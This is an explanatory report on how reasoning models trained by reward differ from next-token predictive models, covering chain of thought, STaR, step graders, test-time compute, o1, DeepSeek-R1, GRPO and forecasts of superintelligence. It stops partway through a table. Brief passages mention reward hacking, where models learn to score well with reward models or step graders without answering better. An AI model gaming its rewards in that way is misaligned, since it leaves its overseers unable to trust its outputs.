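# Reasoning models compared with predictive models, and forecasts of their path to superintelligence

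## What a predictive language model is, and what counts as superintelligence

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on networks of this kind. For years developers built most of a model's ability by training it to predict the next piece of existing text, using a large share of what people have put on the internet. In this report, a "predictive model" is a language model trained only in that way. Since 2024 the leading companies have added another long stage of training, which rewards a model for working through problems in written steps and reaching correct answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and many forecasters treat their arrival as the start of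 a path to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Predicting the next token

Before a network processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Its dataset of 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

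The network is nearly always a version of the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step compares the current position with the earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights, and pulls in information from each earlier position in proportion to its weight. This is how a pronoun can pick up information about the noun it refers to. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last block, the network converts the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce text, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

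Earlier designs mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues dropped this step-by-step processing (recurrence) in the transformer, so it can train on all positions of a passage at once. This made very large training runs practical.

In symbols, the model splits the probability of a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ into a chain of next-token probabilities, and training minimises the sum of their negative logarithms:

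$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the true next token is "mat" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25. The loss at that position is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

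That formula doesn't include truth or usefulness, so a popular falsehood is as good a training target as a theorem. But some tokens are hard to predict without a real ability. To put high probability on the correct number after an equals sign, a network needs something that works like arithmetic, unless it has memorised the sum. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested the abilities that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, had gained from learning to predict text. They gave it each task as plain text, sometimes with a few worked examples, and left its parameters unchanged. On some tasks it came close to systems trained specifically for them.

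### Why each token gets the same computation

*Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a transformer with $L$ blocks applies exactly $L$ blocks to each token. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that one pass takes roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For GPT-3 that comes to about 350 billion operations, whether the next token completes a cliché or answers a long multiplication. A smaller part of the computation grows with the length of the text the model is reading, so the total varies with length but not with difficulty.

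This is a serious limit for a system that has to answer hard questions, because the network cannot do more computation for a difficult token than for an easy one. Extra computation can come only from a different architecture or from generating more tokens. Each additional token adds another pass through the network and leaves text that later passes can read.

Researchers have also worked on the architectural route. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) belongs to a line of work on networks that apply the same block a variable number of times, so that depth can differ from one token to the next. Rauba and colleagues found reason for caution about one branch of this work, in which the model refines a hidden "reasoning" state several times before each token. They gave several small designs the same number of block passes and tested them on adding numbers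 digit by digit. This design got 12% of characters right, compared with 80% for an ordinary transformer and 66% for one that reuses a single block. The models were tiny, and the researchers say larger ones might behave differently. The reasoning models of 2024 and after became known for the other route, writing more tokens.

### What the scaling laws said

Between 2020 and 2022 the main argument for building bigger predictive models was a set of curves. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power (compute) spent on training. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered. For parameters, with enough data, the fit was

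$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent was smaller still, about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and on the same curve halving it would take roughly a million times the compute. What made the curves attractive was their regularity, since a company could run small experiments and estimate what a much more expensive run would achieve. They are fits to data over a limited range all the same, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, classes them as local empirical models with no claim to be universal theorems.

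The first version of the recipe also got the balance between model size and training data wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of a tenfold increase in computing budget for size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Companies followed the advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a tenfold increase in budget means about 3.2 times as much of each.

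They traced part of the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter adjustments as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run. Performance measured partway through a run was therefore worse than it would have been if the run had been planned to stop there, and this skewed the trade-off between size and data. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) to train a smaller model, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and needed much less compute to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have reproduced the equal-growth result, though one of them found that the best ratio is lower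 when the data are better.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The last two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but $E$ stays fixed because it represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no predictor can remove.

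These laws predict loss, but a drop in loss doesn't show which new problems a model will be able to solve. They also tie progress to the supply of text. If tokens must grow as fast as parameters, training will eventually require more good writing than people have produced. Neither law covers training by reward.

### From base model to chatbot

Next-token training produces a network called a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. It may well respond by asking for the capital of Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions tend to appear in lists in its training text.

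Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that OpenAI used to fix this in GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings (33,000 prompts).
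3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores (31,000 prompts).

The effect was large for so little data. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, answers from models trained this way contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

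A chatbot's network still produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so the common claim that it "just predicts the next token" correctly describes its output. But the claim doesn't describe the training in step 3, where there is no existing text to predict. The model writes a complete answer, receives one number for it, and becomes more likely to write answers of the kind that score well. After this training, its probabilities no longer estimate how a document would continue. The goals of predicting text and scoring well can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for human approval made the model worse on several standard language tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary next-token training back in.

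ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, was already more than a predictive model in the strict sense, because its training also used scores from a network that imitates contractors' preferences. A model can learn to get high scores from such a network without giving better answers. Reasoning models' training relies heavily on automatic checks instead, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. The contrast between "predictive" and "reasoning" models is therefore a little too simple, because the first language model most people used was something in between.

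### Two other uses of "predictive"

In policy debates, "predictive AI" usually means software that forecasts outcomes for individual people, such as whether a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend. These systems learn from records of past cases and output a risk score. The well-known objections are that the scores are often inaccurate and can reproduce old discrimination. A language model predicts the next token of a text, so evidence about one kind of system is of little use in judging the other.

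The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses "predictive" in another way. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by hiding part of an input, such as a region of an image or the next moments of a video, and predicting an abstract summary of the hidden part from a summary of the visible part. Because it doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, it can ignore detail that nobody could predict, like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun proposes JEPA as an alternative to language models, which he thinks will not lead to human-level intelligence. This report does not count JEPA as a predictive model.

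### Superintelligence and the milestones before it

The idea of superintelligence is older than language models. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

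Good's definition includes nothing a forecaster can measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has done the most to divide the path to superintelligence into steps with stated tests. The tests below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Each test is applied as if the system were dropped into the present day.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
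| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's compute, the AI alone is as productive at coding as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the compute, the AI's research judgement equals that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
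| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

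The step from AC to SAR depends on what the group calls research taste, which means choosing which directions to pursue, picking experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. An AC can write all the code for an experiment and still judge poorly whether it is worth running. The step from SAR to TED-AI extends the AI's ability from one profession to nearly all of them. The group calls its method of translating between the two very rough.

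None of these could be observed directly. No company is going to choose between all its engineers and all its AI, so even the arrival of AC would have to be inferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The measure they first relied on was the length of coding task that an AI can complete, and they do not know what length would correspond to AC, or whether any finite length would.

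The definitions of these labels have also changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first used "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) in *Takeoff Forecast* for a system that works 30 times faster than the best human researcher and runs in 30 times as many copies. By December 2025 the group had dropped both requirements, so a SAR forecast from April 2025 is for a harder target than one from late 2026. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, is even less precise. The group had largely abandoned the term in December 2025, then used it as a synonym for TED-AI in a chart in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

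A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, shows how much a definition can matter. Respondents gave a median of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for when all human occupations would become fully automatable. Occupations are made of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be carefully thought out. A journalist could honestly report either one as the experts' date for human-level AI.

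Forecasts by specialists need the same care. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, dates a different milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development. The model is meant to predict when AC or SAR will arrive, not what comes after, so comparing its date of around 2032 with someone else's date for superintelligence would be a mistake.

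A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so anyone who expects a SAR in 2027 must also expect an AC by the end of 2027. A date for AC implies much less about superintelligence, so two people can agree on when coding will be automated and still be decades apart on when superintelligence will arrive. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer or never arrive.

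Forecasts can also differ because they assume different conditions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect SAR in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely could accept all of their modelling and still forecast a later year.

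## Getting predictive models to work in steps (2022 to 2024)

A transformer's fixed computation per token limits which questions it can answer immediately. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found that much of this limit came from how people were using the models. Predictive models could already solve many multi-step problems if they wrote out the steps before answering. They could solve even more if someone sampled many attempts and had a good way to choose among them.

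### Chain-of-thought prompting

People usually gave a predictive model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, each a question followed by its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working between the question and the answer. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The working is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.

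They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the examples didn't show working, the model answered 27. When the examples showed working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They called the written working a chain of thought.

The main test was GSM8K, grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations each. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, without changing either model's parameters. PaLM had been trained only to predict the next token, so the ability was already present in a predictive model and the prompt brought it out.

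Worked examples helped only big models. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly worse with them (4.1%, down from 4.9%), and small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. Worked examples also made no difference on easy questions. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without them.

Wei and colleagues tested which part of the method mattered and found that scores improved only when the model wrote useful reasoning before its answer. They used LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model that scored 6.5% without showing its working and 14.3% with it. The model scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before answering, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots, which adds tokens but no content, and 6.1% when it gave the answer before the reasoning.

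The exact examples could matter a lot too. On a coin-flipping task, LaMDA's accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the examples. But other researchers soon found that the instruction "let's think step by step" also helped, even without examples.

### Why written steps help

Some problems consist of operations that depend on one another. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. To find where the first cup ends up, one can go through the shuffles in order. A shortcut is to merge each pair of neighbouring shuffles into one, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which handles 100 shuffles in seven rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer has a fixed number of blocks. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer of fixed depth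 can find the cup's final position for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps.

A model can get around the problem by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, so that the next pass through the network starts from there and has only one more shuffle to work out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because a result from the last block goes back into the first block as a token. The depth of the network limits how many operations the model can do in sequence without written steps, but writing $T$ steps lets it do $T$ operations in sequence.

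They tested this by training small transformers from scratch on the shuffling task. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, no better than guessing among five positions, while models that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved the task. To check whether the steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back in. This group did worse than the one that wrote its steps.

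In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. Here $n$ is the length of the input.

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more; they found no concrete problem where so few steps help |
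| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide, including the shuffling task |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues proved by construction that any circuit of simple logic gates can run as a chain of thought, with one token per gate. At each step, attention looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens, the feed-forward step computes the result, and the model outputs it as a token for later gates to use. This also explains why the dots failed, since a dot is always the same token and can't carry a result forward.

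A 2026 overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, gives the same general picture and adds that with no limit on the chain's length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But these theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Some of the proofs also use an idealised form of attention, and a polynomial number of steps can be far too many to run, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. The theory does establish that the number of written steps is a computational resource, much like running time.

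### Voting over many attempts

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that they could cancel out many of the errors by sampling 40 different chains per question and taking the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. To get different chains, they drew each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one, which gives a single chain. On GSM8K, the method raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

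Majority voting works because chains that go wrong tend to reach different wrong answers. Suppose 16 of 40 chains reach the right answer and the other 24 are spread evenly over eight wrong ones. The right answer wins with 16 votes to 3 for each wrong answer, although most of the chains were wrong. But if the model usually makes the same mistake, the wrong answer wins, and drawing more samples makes that more certain.

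Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is not much use for proofs or essays. Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probabilities, but this didn't improve on a plain count because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities.

### Training on the model's own correct solutions

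Voting leaves the model as it was, so every new question costs another 40 samples. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used good attempts to improve the model itself. Their method, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only a handful of worked examples:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose final answer is correct.
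3. For each question it failed, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps the attempts that succeed and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept, then start again with the newly trained model.

With this method, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The same model trained to give answers directly scored 60.0%, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J's score nearly doubled but remained low, rising from 5.8% to 10.7%.

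STaR is close to reinforcement learning. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The direction in which to change the parameters, so as to raise the expected reward, is then

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its known answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the reasoning and answer that the model wrote. For a wrong answer the first factor is zero and the attempt drops out, which is what the filter in step 2 does. The reward training behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1 later built on the same signal.

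STaR works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, got too few answers right, even in simple arithmetic, for the loop to improve it. The filter also tests only the final answer. On a question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five, and the reasoning that came before it goes into the training set, however bad it is. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of these came from bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Researchers continued to use STaR as a point of comparison, and *EpiCaR* (2026) notes another drawback, that it often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether the model is right.

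### Grading each step

The obvious way to catch lucky guesses is to check the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people do this on a large scale. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, and human labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers used the marks up to the first mistake in each solution, which gave them 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained a second model on these labels to grade solutions and, for comparison, trained another grader only on whether the final answer was right.

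The step grader gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of the ten falls to 0.10, the score drops to 0.06, so a single clear mistake can give a long solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues used the graders to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. With the step grader, the system solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. They also tested the graders on 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in the training data, with 100 attempts at each. The step grader chose a correct solution for 72.9% of these questions, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

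The two graders had learned from quite different sets of solutions, so the gap between them may not have come only from the type of feedback. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which only the feedback varied, and step grading again did better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two types of feedback, but on easier, grade-school problems.

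None of this involved training the model that wrote the solutions. Using step grades to reward that model was harder. Human labels are expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one of several attempts to check steps without them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit a step grader, just as it can exploit the reward models used for chatbots.

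### Pass@k and the problem of choosing

Neither a vote nor a grader can choose a correct answer that the model never produced. The share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is called pass@k, and it sets a ceiling on every method of choosing. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A 5% chance per attempt gives $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, over 100 attempts.

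This calculation is for one problem. Across many problems, the average success rate doesn't determine pass@100. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, it will solve nearly all of them at least once in 100 attempts at each. If it always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is the same, but its pass@100 is only 5%.

Putting a measured success rate into the formula also gives estimates that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a better way. Generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that $k$ of them picked at random include at least one success:

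$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in ten attempts and $k = 5$, this gives 50%, whereas the simple formula gives 41%.

How reliably a correct answer can be picked out of many attempts depends on the task. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model attempt MATH problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when a vote or a learned grader had to choose the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods failed to select a correct answer for more than half the problems.

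In programming, tests can be used to select a correct solution from many attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. These figures rely on the benchmark's own tests to identify correct fixes, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have tests that good.

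A high pass@k isn't always evidence of skill. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on a single attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so some of those successes were probably lucky guesses. With unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach 100%. This matters because researchers later used pass@k to compare base models with reasoning models.

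### Bigger models or more time per question

With these methods, companies could use computing power either to train a larger model or to let a smaller one do more work on each question, which is known as using test-time compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on the MATH benchmark, using a version of Google's PaLM 2.

Snell and colleagues gave the model extra computation in two ways. In one, it revised its answer several times in a row. In the other, a step grader scored partial solutions and a search program continued the most promising ones. OpenAI's 800,000 labels were not much help, because a grader trained on them was prone to giving high scores to wrong solutions from PaLM 2. Snell and colleagues instead had the model finish each partial solution many times and used the share of completions that reached the correct answer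 as the grade, which needs no human labels.

The best method depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, the first attempt usually took roughly the right approach, so revising it worked well. Harder questions needed a search over different approaches. When the researchers sorted questions into five levels of difficulty and picked the best method for each, they could match the usual approach (draw many answers and take the one the grader scores highest) with about a quarter of the computation. This overstates the saving, because they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per question and didn't count the computation those attempts used.

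They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total cost. The large model costs 14 times as much per token to train and to use, and training either model costs about three times as much per token as using it. If both models train on $X$ tokens and the large one will generate $Y$ tokens in its lifetime, the small one can generate $14 + 39X/Y$ times as many for the same total cost. This multiple is about 400 when $X$ is ten times $Y$, and about 18 when $Y$ is ten times $X$.

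On easy and medium questions, the small model with extra time often beat the large one. On hard questions, the result depended on the ratio of $X$ to $Y$. On the hardest questions, extra time made very little difference, and a larger model was a better use of compute. This may be because, under the pass@k formula, repeated attempts can raise a 5% chance of success to near certainty but can't raise a chance of zero.

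Later studies found larger gains, but again found that results depended on circumstances. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen method can beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and found that none was best in every case.

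Snell and colleagues had to train PaLM 2 to revise its answers and to check steps, because even strong commercial models did both badly when only prompted to. They expected developers to build these abilities into future models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the month after their paper appeared.

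## Training models to reason by reward (2024 to 2026)

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 likely to write out a long chain of thought, so users no longer had to show it worked examples or tell it to go step by step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023, more than a year before o1's release. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and, unlike OpenAI, published its training method.

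### What o1 gained

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. The figures below are for one attempt per question, except the Codeforces ratings, which come from simulated contests that allowed ten submissions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths exam for the strongest US high-school students | 9.3% | 74.4% |
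| MATH, high-school competition problems | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, a broad test across 57 subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The gains were very uneven. MMLU scores hardly rose, though GPT-4o's score had left little room for improvement. Within GPQA, physics scores rose by 33 points and biology scores by fewer than 8. This roughly fits the idea that writing out steps helps most when an answer takes several operations that depend on one another. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing tasks.

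OpenAI also found that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and, separately, with the amount of compute it could use per question. OpenAI's charts of both results show compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

Sampling many attempts still helped. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned grader raised it to 93%. OpenAI trained another version further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose which programs to submit, compared with an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, which shows that the model could write much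 better programs than the system could reliably pick out.

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, o1 did not start from GPT-4o, so the table doesn't isolate what reward training adds. OpenAI's post also leaves out the algorithm and the training questions.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a before-and-after test

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) comes much closer to a clean measurement. DeepSeek took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it only with rewards for its own attempts to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

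DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, with markers around each. A program gave two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers properly. It compared final answers to maths problems with known ones and ran code against a set of tests. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions and did not score the reasoning. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can verify the result.

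R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts. A user would have noticed a smaller gain, because the starting score came from a raw base model, which is bad at taking exams. ARC Prize, which runs abstract puzzle benchmarks, quotes an AIME score of about 40% for DeepSeek V3, probably for the finished chatbot, which was built from the same base with some ordinary fine-tuning. R1-Zero's final score is still nearly double that. On ARC-AGI-1, one of ARC Prize's own benchmarks, R1-Zero scored only 14%.

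R1-Zero's responses also grew longer during training, eventually reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per question, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. This is probably because attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were correct more often, so training made them more common. DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, and both accuracy and length jumped.

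Partway through training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reviewing its work. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". The change in behaviour is real, but the word counts are not evidence of the inner experience that the phrase suggests. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after peer review at *Nature*.

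### Two objectives compared

Write $p_\theta$ for the network's probabilities, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Next-token training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{existing text}}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

Reward training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \text{questions}}\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(q,o)\big],$$

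where $q$ is a question, $o$ is an attempt that the model itself writes, and $R$ is the score. The important difference is where the text comes from. In the upper formula, people (mostly) have already written $x$, and the model's job is to find it unsurprising. In the lower one, the model writes $o$, and if the model changes, so does the text it learns from.

Suppose nine out of ten web pages about a puzzle give the same wrong answer and the tenth gives the right one. The best possible predictor assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.9. If it samples from its predictions, it is right one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.1. The best possible model under the reward objective always gives the right answer, however rare that answer is on the web.

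The objectives also differ in how they treat variety. A good predictor has to spread its probability over all the ways a text might continue, but a model trained by reward can earn the maximum reward by writing one correct solution the same way every time. Verma describes runs in which the model's output lost most of its variety during training, a failure known as entropy collapse. This hinders learning because a model that always writes the same thing has no better attempts to learn from.

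Despite these differences, reward training changes a model's parameters much as next-token training does. As in STaR, it makes the model's own text more probable, rather than existing text, but it multiplies each change by a score.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here means the language model choosing tokens. One step of GRPO, with a group of eight attempts at a single question, goes as follows:

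1. The model samples eight different attempts.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Say two of the eight are correct.
3. The training software converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

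If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
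|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
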